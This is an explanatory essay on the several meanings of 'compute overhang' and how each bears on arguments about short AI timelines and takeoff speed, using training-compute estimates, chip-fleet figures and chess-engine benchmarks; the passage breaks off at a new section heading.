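# What "compute overhang" means, and how each meaning changes the argument about short AI timelines

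## The disputed claim and the terms it uses

A compute overhang is a gap between the computing power that exists and the computing power that AI is using or needs. The term comes up in arguments about when advanced AI will arrive and how abruptly things will change around that time. The worry is that if a large reserve of chips sits idle or is busy with something else, AI could improve very suddenly once somebody finds a reason or a way to use it. People who share this worry often have different reserves in mind and do not always notice the difference.

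On 24 February 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, published the company's plans in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In a footnote, he described four possible futures, in which AGI could come soon or far in the future and the "takeoff" from the first AGI to more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four. He preferred the early date because shorter timelines seemed easier to combine with coordination, and because he thought they would leave "less of a compute overhang" and so probably make the takeoff slower. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

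A good deal hangs on the second reason. A company that builds AI has commercial grounds for moving quickly whatever the risks, and the remark about overhang is what makes moving quickly look like a safety measure. (The full argument has several further premises.)

Readers reprinted the essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned with AI risk write, and one commenter there struggled to see how Altman's remark could be true. In early 2023 AI companies could still greatly increase the computing power behind their models by spending more. If AGI came within a few years, much of that capacity would still be unused, so short timelines would seem to go with more overhang, the reverse of what Altman wrote. The commenter thought the claim might hold if AGI depended on one or a few decisive insights, because hardware would accumulate for as long as researchers failed to find them.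 But the same commenter had thought many people in the field were fairly confident that progress does not come in jumps of that kind.

The commenter was apparently Lukas Gloor, who made the same argument in a signed memo in May 2023, *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*. He distinguished two phases. During "ramp-up", the largest training runs use more and more computation because developers spend more and get more computation for their money. Once developers have "ramped up", the leading developer is already spending the most it is willing to spend on a run, and further growth comes almost entirely from cheaper hardware, plus a little from growth in the world economy. Gloor argued that if AGI arrives during ramp-up, faster progress now mainly brings the date forward and can change the takeoff only slightly, because developers still have ample room to scale up. Faster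 progress now can make the takeoff much slower only if AGI needs so much computation that ramp-up ends before anyone builds it.

Altman and Gloor may not disagree on any facts about chips. To tell whether they do, the reader needs to understand the terms they both used.

### Compute, timelines and takeoff

Compute is computing power. People measure the compute used in a training run in operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. They measure the compute of a stock of chips in operations per second. Multiplying that rate by the length of a run in seconds gives the run's total operations. A data centre that performs 10²⁰ operations a second and trains one model for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds) uses a little under 10²⁷ operations. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a run of 10²⁸ operations is two orders of magnitude larger than a run of 10²⁶.

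Training compute is the computation developers use to build a model, which involves repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers against text and other data until the model performs well. Inference compute is what they or their customers use afterwards, each time they run the finished model. Much of the same hardware can do both, so when a training run ends, the chips that built the model are free to run it. The same chips can therefore be relevant to two different arguments about overhang.

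Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose one method reaches a certain level of skill with 10²⁶ operations and a better one reaches it with 10²⁵. For reaching that level, switching to the better method is equivalent to keeping the old one and buying ten times as many chips. Such gains are large in practice. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a newsletter essay on the state of AI, credits the leading American companies with cutting the cost of a given level of capability tenfold a year. Progress at that average rate could come from hundreds of small refinements or from occasional large advances separated by long periods of little change, and for some kinds of overhang this difference matters more than the average rate.

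Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AGI, and "short" means soon. They depend on what counts as AGI. Altman's phrase is "generally smarter than humans". Tom Davidson, who built a quantitative model of AI progress, defines AGI slightly differently in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Gloor used the term "transformative AI" instead. In *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet* (2023), Daniel Bashir suggested that writers might drop the word "AGI" and just say what they mean. For arguments about overhang, it is enough to define AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at human level.

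Takeoff is the period of rapid progress around AGI. "Slow" and "fast" describe how long it lasts, while "continuous" and "discontinuous" describe whether capability jumps. A takeoff could be both fast and continuous if AI passed through every intermediate level of ability within a few weeks.

Writers also disagree about when takeoff starts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularize the phrase "hardware overhang", asked how quickly AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it, so he starts takeoff at AGI. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano later defended a slow takeoff that is well under way before AGI exists. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Taboo “compute overhang”* traced part of the confusion about overhangs to this change in the starting point. Davidson's work follows the newer usage. He asked whether human-level AI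 will arrive suddenly and unexpectedly or follow many years of AI that is nearly as capable, and his model measures takeoff from the point where AI could do a fifth of cognitive tasks to the point where it could do all of them.

Whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow can depend on where the measurement starts. AI might go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in eighteen months because developers spend heavily on ever larger training runs, then improve slowly for a decade because the money has run out. That takeoff would be fast by Davidson's definition, which measures the eighteen months, and slow by Bostrom's, which measures the progress after them.

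Altman's footnote follows the older usage, since the takeoff in it runs from the initial AGI to its successors. But much of his main text is about the years before AGI, when he wanted OpenAI to release successively more powerful systems so that governments and the public could adjust while the stakes were still low. He also expected a transition that starts slowly to go "pretty quickly in the final stages". So it is clear from the footnote which takeoff a smaller overhang would slow down, but less clear from the essay as a whole. This matters for Gloor's puzzle because unused room to enlarge training runs can speed up progress towards AGI, and any room left when AGI arrives can speed up progress afterwards.

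### What a claim about overhang has to specify

Researchers have no agreed definition of "overhang", and *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that they use several. When its author asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant to them, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition was useless, because arbitrarily good methods could train human-level AI on very little hardware. In that sense, enough hardware has existed for some time, and nothing follows from it. A statement about hardware is informative only if we know which algorithms the hardware is supposed to run.

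A claim about overhang is definite enough to be true or false only if the speaker specifies the algorithms, whose compute it is, when that compute is available, and what somebody would use it for.

The same author held that forecasts should depend on how much hardware a lab is using and how much it could use if it wanted, not on the global supply. This seems right for training runs, because no single company can commandeer every chip in the world. It is less obvious for other uses, because if many organisations obtained copies of the same model, all of their chips would count.

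It is easy to overlook when the compute in an overhang could be used, and Second Thoughts provides a good example. The essay uses "overhang" to mean the untapped potential that existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, chiefly for video games, and their factories could switch to designs better suited to AI. By the essay's figures, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. But converting that potential took years of orders and factory work, so a laboratory could not have used it for a huge training job in the spring of 2022. The essay also describes a shortage in 2026, with demand exceeding supply and rents for four-year-old chips rising after a long decline. Anyone who counts only chips already installed in data centres would probably say, reasonably, that the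 overhang of 2022 was much smaller than the essay claims.

A speaker may mean the algorithms in use today, those that a future insight would supply, or those that AI systems might discover after AGI. The choice can change the estimated compute requirement by many orders of magnitude. A project that can carry out 10²⁷ operations has a hundredth of what it needs if AGI takes 10²⁹, but a hundred times what it needs if AGI takes 10²⁵.

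Uses of the term vary most in what the compute is for, which may be to train a bigger model, to run many copies of an existing one, or to get better software out of the same machines. One commenter under *Taboo "compute overhang"* listed seven things they had been using the term for, and suspected there were more. The list included the chance that a couple of hackers in a garage make a breakthrough one would expect only from a top laboratory, how quickly developers will reduce the compute an AGI needs once they have one, and the gap between the compute needed to build an advanced system and the compute needed to run it. These are all reasonable things to think about, but we would learn rather little about the others by measuring one.

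### Three quantities

For training, three quantities fill in the blanks. Let A be the most compute that one project could use for a training run within about a year. Let U be the compute used in the largest training run so far. Let R be the training compute that AGI would need with the algorithms available at the time.

A depends on money as well as chips. The limit of about a year excludes chips from factories that haven't been built yet. U is the easiest of the three to estimate because it concerns runs that have already happened. R is the hardest because nobody can measure it before AGI exists, and informed guesses differ by several orders of magnitude. U rises when developers do larger runs, A rises as chips become cheaper and budgets grow, and R falls with algorithmic progress.

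The ratio A/U measures the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggests this as the best candidate for a standard definition of the term. The ratio A/R compares the compute a project could gather with the compute AGI requires. An invented example shows how much the two ratios can differ.

Suppose the largest run so far used 10²⁶ operations (U), one project could assemble 10²⁸ within the year (A), and AGI would take 10³⁰ with current methods (R). A/U is then 100, so the largest run could grow a hundredfold. A/R is one hundredth, so even a run using all the available compute would fall well short of AGI. If a single insight then cut R to 10²⁵ while the stock of chips stayed the same, A/U would still be 100, but A/R would rise to 1,000, and the largest run already completed would have used ten times the compute that AGI now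 needs.

The example comes close to the original dispute if one number is changed. If the leading project had already been spending all it could, U and A would both have been 10²⁸ before the insight. A/U would then be 1, and a person who measures overhang that way would report none. A/R would still be 1,000 after the insight, so a person who measures overhang that way would report three orders of magnitude, even though both people were describing the same chips at the same time.

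### Five meanings in use

People use "compute overhang" for at least five different gaps, and most of the short names given to them here are labels of convenience.

- The scale-up overhang is the room to enlarge training runs quickly with current algorithms, or A divided by U.
- The waiting overhang is the surplus of hardware on the day a missing insight arrives, or A divided by R on that day.
- The copies overhang is the number of copies of the first AGI that existing hardware could run at once.
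- The post-AGI overhang is how much more capable AI could quickly become, once AGI exists, through better software on the same compute.
- The pause overhang is the jump in training compute that becomes possible when the authorities lift a limit on training or a developer evades it.

They fill in the four blanks as follows.

| Overhang | Whose compute | Available when | Which algorithms | Used for |
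|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | One project's | Within about a year | Current ones | A larger training run |
| Waiting | One project's | When the insight arrives | Those the insight makes possible | Training AGI |
| Copies | That of whoever can run the model | When the first AGI exists | The first AGI's own | Running many copies |
| Post-AGI | The amount that built the first AGI | Soon after AGI | Better ones found with AI's help | More capability from the same compute |
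| Pause | That of a developer free of the limit | When the limit ends or fails | Those of that day | A larger training run |

The post-AGI overhang is a gap in intelligence rather than compute. It is the difference between the intelligence people get from a fixed amount of compute when they first build AGI and the intelligence AI could get from the same amount after a few rounds of improving its own software. The commenter who proposed the name under *Taboo "compute overhang"* first described it as the gap between the compute used to build the first AGI and the compute a more efficient design would need, but corrected this after another reader could not follow it.

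## Room to scale up with current algorithms

The scale-up overhang is A divided by U, where A is the most compute one project could put into a training run within about a year and U is the compute used in the largest run so far. A ratio of 10 means one order of magnitude of room to scale up, and a ratio of 1,000 means three.

AGI is not part of this ratio. A lab might be able to train on a hundred times more compute and get only a somewhat better chatbot. The claim that R is below A is much stronger, because it means a project could reach AGI with today's algorithms before it had scaled training to the limit. The LessWrong commenter who puzzled over Altman's remark gave this as the first of two ways the world might already be in an overhang. In that scenario, timelines would be very short, and developers could reach transformative AI with current methods, plus some obvious adjustments, for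 less than the effort of a Manhattan Project.

To see how the two claims differ, suppose U is 10²⁷ operations and A is 10²⁸. If R is 5×10²⁷, a run five times larger than the record would produce AGI, and the developer could then double that compute. If R is 10³¹, the developer has the same tenfold room to scale up but would need 1,000 times the available compute to reach AGI. Decent data on chips and budgets is enough to estimate A/U, but judging whether R is below A also requires a forecast of what larger models will be able to do.

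### An estimate from 2020

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a few examples. Soon afterwards the researcher Andy Jones wrote on LessWrong that he was worried AI was in an overhang. He meant a situation in which people could have built transformative AI for quite some time but haven't, because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody does build it, it is far more capable than anyone expected. In this situation R is below A and nobody has noticed. Most of his numbers, however, were about A and U.

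Jones estimated that the compute for GPT-3 cost about $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion or so on capital projects, so he thought any of them could plausibly spend $1 billion or more on scaling GPT-3 up a hundredfold. He also thought developers were paying at least ten times too much for each unit of compute, though he suspected that other bottlenecks would keep them from eliminating all of the excess. Altogether, he thought a model 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 was possible in the very near term. He expected GPT-3 to prompt projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, on timelines of months.

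Developers did make those increases, but it took them years. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 5×10²⁵ operations, though that estimate is imprecise, and that xAI's Grok 4 took ten times as many. The highest Epoch estimate so far, as published by Our World in Data, is about 9.4×10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
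|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1×10²³ | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5×10²⁵ | 160 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | 1,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9.4×10²⁶ | 3,000 |

Nine months after his post, Jones called it "shrill" and said reality had fallen well short of his fears. He still believed that companies could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets, but he thought he had misjudged how hard it would be to convince the people who controlled those budgets.

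Jones's own figures give a second reason. GPT-3 had needed chips worth about 1 per cent of what Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, sold to data centres in a quarter. At the same efficiency, a run a hundred times larger would have taken a whole quarter's sales, and one a thousand times larger would have taken two and a half years' sales. A technology giant could have afforded the larger project, but it could not have bought the chips within a year unless it got much more work out of each one. The upper end of Jones's range therefore reflected how much a company could spend more than it reflected A.

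### Training runs and chip stocks in late 2026

People outside the companies know less about U than the table suggests. Our World in Data has no compute figure for about half of the notable models in Epoch's database, including many of the newest leading models. Most of the available figures are outside estimates, and in December 2026 one developer gave a reason to distrust them.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10²⁶ operations. It adds that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post about the announcement, adds that the figure covers both pretraining, which teaches a model to predict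 text, and reinforcement learning, which then rewards it for doing tasks well. By comparison, xAI's Grok 3 had already passed 10²⁶ operations in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected from the trend at the time that around 30 models would be above that line by the start of 2027.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of large models, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. He guessed about 3×10²⁶ FLOPs for Fable 5.0, and about 1.5×10²⁷ for a larger run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. But he also revised his earlier guess of 3×10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models, which now looked several times too high. If outsiders have overestimated OpenAI's runs in the same way, U is smaller than the table suggests and the overhang is larger. The same error may not apply to OpenAI,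 though. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

Chips are easier to count. Researchers measure them in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total above 15 million in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, based on power figures OpenAI disclosed, and that Anthropic had significantly fewer but probably over a million.

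These counts allow a rough calculation of A. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and it is reasonable to assume that a large run gets 40 per cent of that. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could then have performed about 6×10²⁷ operations in 100 days, or six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The fleet has grown since. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch, Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year. If its stock of chips also tripled during 2026, it could now perform about 1.8×10²⁸ operations in 100 days, or nineteen times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The scale-up overhang in late 2026 is therefore about one order of magnitude, if a lab is willing to use all its chips for a single training run.

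It is less clear whether the room is growing or shrinking. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If those rates continued, training runs would catch up with the hardware. But the latest figures suggest the opposite. The compute used in the largest estimated training run slightly less than doubled between Grok 4, in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Unless someone has secretly trained a much larger model, the overhang has probably widened since the middle of 2025.

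### Chips that are already busy

Anthropic's training runs look small relative to its hardware. On the same assumptions, a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days, and 3 per cent of them could do it in 100 days. This does not show that the other 97 per cent were idle.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. The final training run for a released model is a small part of that research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the rest: researchers come up with ideas and write code to test them, but they need chips to run the tests and find out which ideas work.

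Customer demand is rising too. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

But a chip that is already in use can still belong to A, because the overhang depends on what a project could put into a run, and a lab can cancel experiments or turn customers away. Cancelling experiments may slow a lab's progress less than one would expect. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. By that formula, a lab that took half its research chips for one big run would slow its software progress by about 27 per cent until the run finished. If its algorithms would otherwise have become six times as efficient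 in a year, which is at the high end of published estimates, then after a three-month run they would be about 11 per cent less efficient than if the lab had left the chips alone. A lab that believed AGI was one large run away would surely accept that loss.

Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would have used about half of the company's chips for three months, which Josh You told the magazine "would be pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute was already going to inference. Researchers had also found that reinforcement learning could improve an existing model for a small fraction of the cost of a larger pretraining run.

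Kaplan's data support that account. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on pretraining but scored lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149. The two companies measure pretraining on different data, so comparisons within one company are safer. For several years, then, a lab could often improve capabilities more through better training methods than through a bigger run.

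The labs' training runs are small relative to their chip fleets, which shows that they have room to scale up, and Anthropic has quite a lot. This is not evidence of the situation Jones feared, in which nobody has noticed the opportunity. The labs know they could train larger models, but until now they have usually had better uses for the chips. The room to scale could still suddenly matter if that changed, for instance if reinforcement learning stopped yielding gains for little compute or a large run gave unexpectedly good results.

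Google and Meta are a special case because their AI labs share the company's chips with other parts of the business. Epoch AI estimates that the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, and thinks it unclear whether the labs use even half of that. Google rents much of its compute to other firms or assigns it to other internal work, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. A third of 15 million H100-equivalents is 5 million, about three times OpenAI's fleet at the same date. Google's executives could therefore raise A substantially without buying more chips, but to do it quickly they would have to break contracts or leave their other products short of compute.

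### What slows a lab down

The calculation above treated OpenAI's fleet as one machine, but a lab's chips are spread across many sites, and training one model across several sites is less efficient than training it at one. In 2025, according to Transformer, xAI's Colossus in Memphis was thought to be the only data centre large enough for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Developers have since built larger ones. According to Epoch, the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. On the assumptions used above, it could perform about 2.4×10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is two and a half times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so a developer that trains at a single site has much less than an order of magnitude of room to scale up.

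The limit also varies by country. By November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's.

Building more sites takes power and money as well as chips. New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost around $35 billion. A run of 10²⁸ operations in 100 days would need the equivalent of 2.9 million H100s, or about four such sites with a total capacity of 4.5 gigawatts. Chips may be the easiest of the three to get. The chip designer Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, although Broadcom's customers had presumably ordered most of those chips long before.

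Data constrains the next step less than one might expect. Jones assumed that training text should grow with the square root of compute, so a model trained with ten times the compute needs about three times the text. He estimated that a GPT-3 a thousand times larger would need 10 trillion tokens, and thought developers would probably find them. They did, but each further increase starts from a much larger base. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, suggests that models may get around a shortage by training on data they generate by interacting with simulations and the real world.

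Engineers also have to get the chips to work together. Jones noted that connecting 500 chips was one challenge and connecting 500,000 was "another entirely", and he was unsure whether the difficulty would stop anyone. Developers now build clusters of that size, but they took several years to learn how.

The need to learn from intermediate runs may be the hardest limit to overcome, because a lab cannot remove it by spending more. Methods that work in small experiments can fail in large runs, and vice versa. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab that tested the design only at the smaller size would probably discard it. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, said a lab wants to be sure it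 has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it spends heavily on a large run.

Grok 4 may be an example of scaling up without a clear payoff in performance. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

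Together, these obstacles spread the overhang out over time rather than eliminate it. A lab that tripled the size of its runs every four months, checking its methods at each step, would use up a tenfold overhang in about eight months. That would be very fast by historical standards, but unlike a single jump, it would give the lab and outside observers an intermediate model to study.

### AGI that arrives with room left

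The first training run to produce AGI by scaling current methods will normally also be the largest run so far. At that point U equals R, and the room left for a successor is A divided by R, which depends heavily on how soon AGI comes.

Suppose A is 10²⁸ today and AGI needs 2×10²⁷ operations, about twice the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Developers could reach AGI within a year or so, then train a successor with five times the compute on chips that already exist. Now suppose AGI needs 10³⁰ operations. Developers would have to build hardware for years first, and by then the leading project might well be spending as much as it could. Further growth would then depend mainly on cheaper hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, it would take nearly six years before a project could afford a training run ten times larger, while a developer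 with a tenfold overhang might scale up that much in one year.

This is Gloor's distinction between ramp-up and what follows it, applied to current numbers. In late 2026 the industry is still ramping up. If AGI arrives soon, developers will still be able to enlarge their training runs quickly, so, other things being equal, it will improve faster afterwards than if it arrives once they have reached the limit. If Altman meant room to scale up when he linked short timelines to a smaller overhang, he had the relationship backwards.

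The argument assumes that developers will approach the limit if timelines are long. The growth of the largest training runs since 2020 supports this assumption, but that growth has slowed since mid-2025. If labs keep prioritizing experiments and serving customers over giant training runs, AGI could arrive in 2035 with as much room left to scale up as if it had arrived in 2027.

The room left to scale up also depends on why AGI comes early. If researchers find better algorithms and cut R from 5×10²⁷ to 10²⁷ while A stays at 10²⁸, AGI arrives sooner and the room grows from twofold to tenfold. If a lab instead reaches AGI sooner by moving to larger training runs faster, it uses up some of that room, and fewer chips will have accumulated by the time it succeeds. A company that wanted to shrink this overhang would therefore have to train larger models sooner, while faster algorithmic progress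 would make the overhang larger.

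## Waiting for a missing algorithmic insight

The scale-up overhang matters if developers can get to AGI by enlarging the methods they already have. But AGI might depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, and chip factories will keep adding hardware while researchers look for it. By the time someone finds it, enough hardware to use it may have existed for years. The waiting overhang measures this surplus as A divided by R on the day the idea is found.

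### Hardware last or software last

Many early forecasts of AGI relied on hardware trends. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discusses an argument made by several prominent writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge. They argued that computers more powerful than a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that programmers would then probably need no more than two decades to write the software for human-level AI, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's blog post about the same work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), discusses a version with the further premise that human-level AI would lead to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves very rapidly.

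Sandberg found the hardware forecast plausible. Critics usually attacked the next step, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program an intelligent one. He and Shulman found a weak but real link between faster hardware and past progress in AI. Better hardware had improved chess programs and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets. But since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI.

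His explanation was that AI depends on rare inventions that researchers have to make one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten, since nobody can plan the next experiment before seeing the results of the last. If so, extra money and chips do little to speed up the decisive invention, which may come after a long run of disappointments.

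What happens after the first AGI then depends on whether hardware or software came last. If hardware came last, the first AGI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford, leaving little for running more copies, and further progress can go only about as fast as hardware improves. If software came last, computers will have been powerful enough long before. The developers can immediately run many copies, or faster or bigger versions, which makes a sudden intelligence explosion possible. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early transition that starts gently, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

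The idea spread quickly among people who worried about AI. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, wrote that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run AI much faster than human speed by the time somebody designs it. In a 2012 footnote, she and Luke Muehlhauser called this situation a "computing overhang".

These writers were mostly thinking about running an AI, but the reasoning also applies to training one. Suppose a project could afford the training run in 2030, but nobody finds the method until 2040. If A grows by a factor of g each year, the overhang after a wait of w years is g to the power w. The first row of this table uses Genewein and colleagues' estimate that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year. The last row is close to the current growth of the leading companies' fleets, which nobody expects to continue for long.

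| Yearly growth in A | Overhang after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2 | 8 | 58 |
| 2-fold | 4 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 3-fold | 9 | 240 | 59,000 |

A transition could still be late and smooth in at least two ways. Forecasters in 2010 used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, and they expected cheap hardware of that power by about 2040. If training AGI takes many orders of magnitude more computation than that, hardware could still be the last missing ingredient in 2060. This is Gloor's case in which ramp-up ends before anyone builds AGI.

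The other possibility is that software improves slowly but in small steps. Just before the final step, no project can train AGI, so A is smaller than R. If that step divides R by k, A/R is then smaller than k. The waiting overhang therefore can't be larger than the final step, assuming somebody builds AGI about as soon as it becomes feasible. If the final step makes training twice as efficient, the overhang is at most twofold, even if researchers have been working on the problem for fifty years. A large overhang requires a large final step, or a new method that can do what the old one could not do with any amount of compute.

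So the argument depends on how much a single algorithmic advance can achieve. Sandberg's claim that inventions are rare doesn't settle that, because a rare invention can still bring only a twofold improvement.

### Measurements from chess

Chess is a convenient source of evidence because players' ratings measure skill consistently over decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. In 2003 the program Deep Junior played at about the same level using 0.015 trillion. Better software had apparently cut the computing power needed a hundredfold in six years.

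Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how old a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program. He ran 10,000 matches pitting Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess engines, against slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older engines. He slowed it down by limiting the number of positions it could examine in a game, then used old benchmarks to work out which machines could have examined that many in the time allowed. He thought his compute estimates were off by perhaps 20 per cent and certainly by less than 50.

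Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second. Intel's fastest 486 chip, used in desktop computers from 1994, could run 70 million. With the right program, an ordinary computer could have beaten the world champion three years before Deep Blue, which had 30 processors and 480 chips built specially for chess. Hippke put the overhang at two to three orders of magnitude at its largest, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. It was smaller on the oldest machines, because a very slow computer can't do much with any algorithm.

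Programmers write for the computers they have, so some apparent software progress may be adaptation to bigger machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) proposed two tests to separate this adaptation from general improvement, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of them. One was to find how little of the old hardware a new engine needs to beat an old one. The other was to find how much of the new hardware the old engine needs to beat the new one. If the new engine could win with 1 per cent of the old hardware, but the old engine needed 10,000 times the new hardware, much of the apparent progress would be adaptation.

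Hippke's experiment was close to the first test, so adaptation to modern machines shouldn't have inflated his result. If anything, that adaptation put Stockfish at a disadvantage, since few people still optimize chess engines for a 486. But Christiano raised another problem that is harder to dismiss. Developers use large computers to produce some of the knowledge in a modern engine, for example by having programs play enormous numbers of games. A 486 could have run Stockfish 8, but programmers in 1994 might not have been able to create it with the machines they had. Similarly, if researchers need many experiments to find the missing method for AGI, chips that look superfluous in hindsight may have been necessary for the search.

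The second test was difficult. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes a match between Stockfish and Rebel 6.0, an engine from the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match could not measure how much worse Rebel was. Hippke got a usable answer from two engines closer in age. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster at running the program. He tested only very fast games, in which software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

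These results are good evidence that software can lower compute requirements by orders of magnitude. They are not examples of a waiting overhang, because hardware was the last thing computers needed to reach Kasparov's level. A computer did so in 1997, and it was one of the most powerful chess machines anyone had built. Chess would have had a waiting overhang if every engine before Stockfish 8 had been hopeless. A computer of 2019 could carry out around 100,000 million instructions per second, and Stockfish needed 68 million to play like Kasparov. The first program to reach his level would have had about 1,500 times the computing power it needed, and computer chess would have gone from hopeless to far beyond the world champion in a day.

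That didn't happen, because the engines in between were not hopeless. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for jumps in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 and found none worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found only one, in 2008, worth about four years.

Progress in chess may be unusually gradual, though. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that he had chosen a field with a long, consistent record, where one would expect small tricks to accumulate slowly. The commenter wrote that for some other problems, a single paper has reduced the compute required by 20 orders of magnitude. I would not infer much about AGI from either kind of case, since nobody knows which it resembles.

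Hippke's work also shows that old hardware may not suit a new method. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, ran comparatively badly on old machines and needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000. If AGI requires a kind of chip that factories have only begun to make, most existing hardware won't count towards A, and the overhang will be small until factories have made more of those chips.

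### A new paradigm that needs little compute

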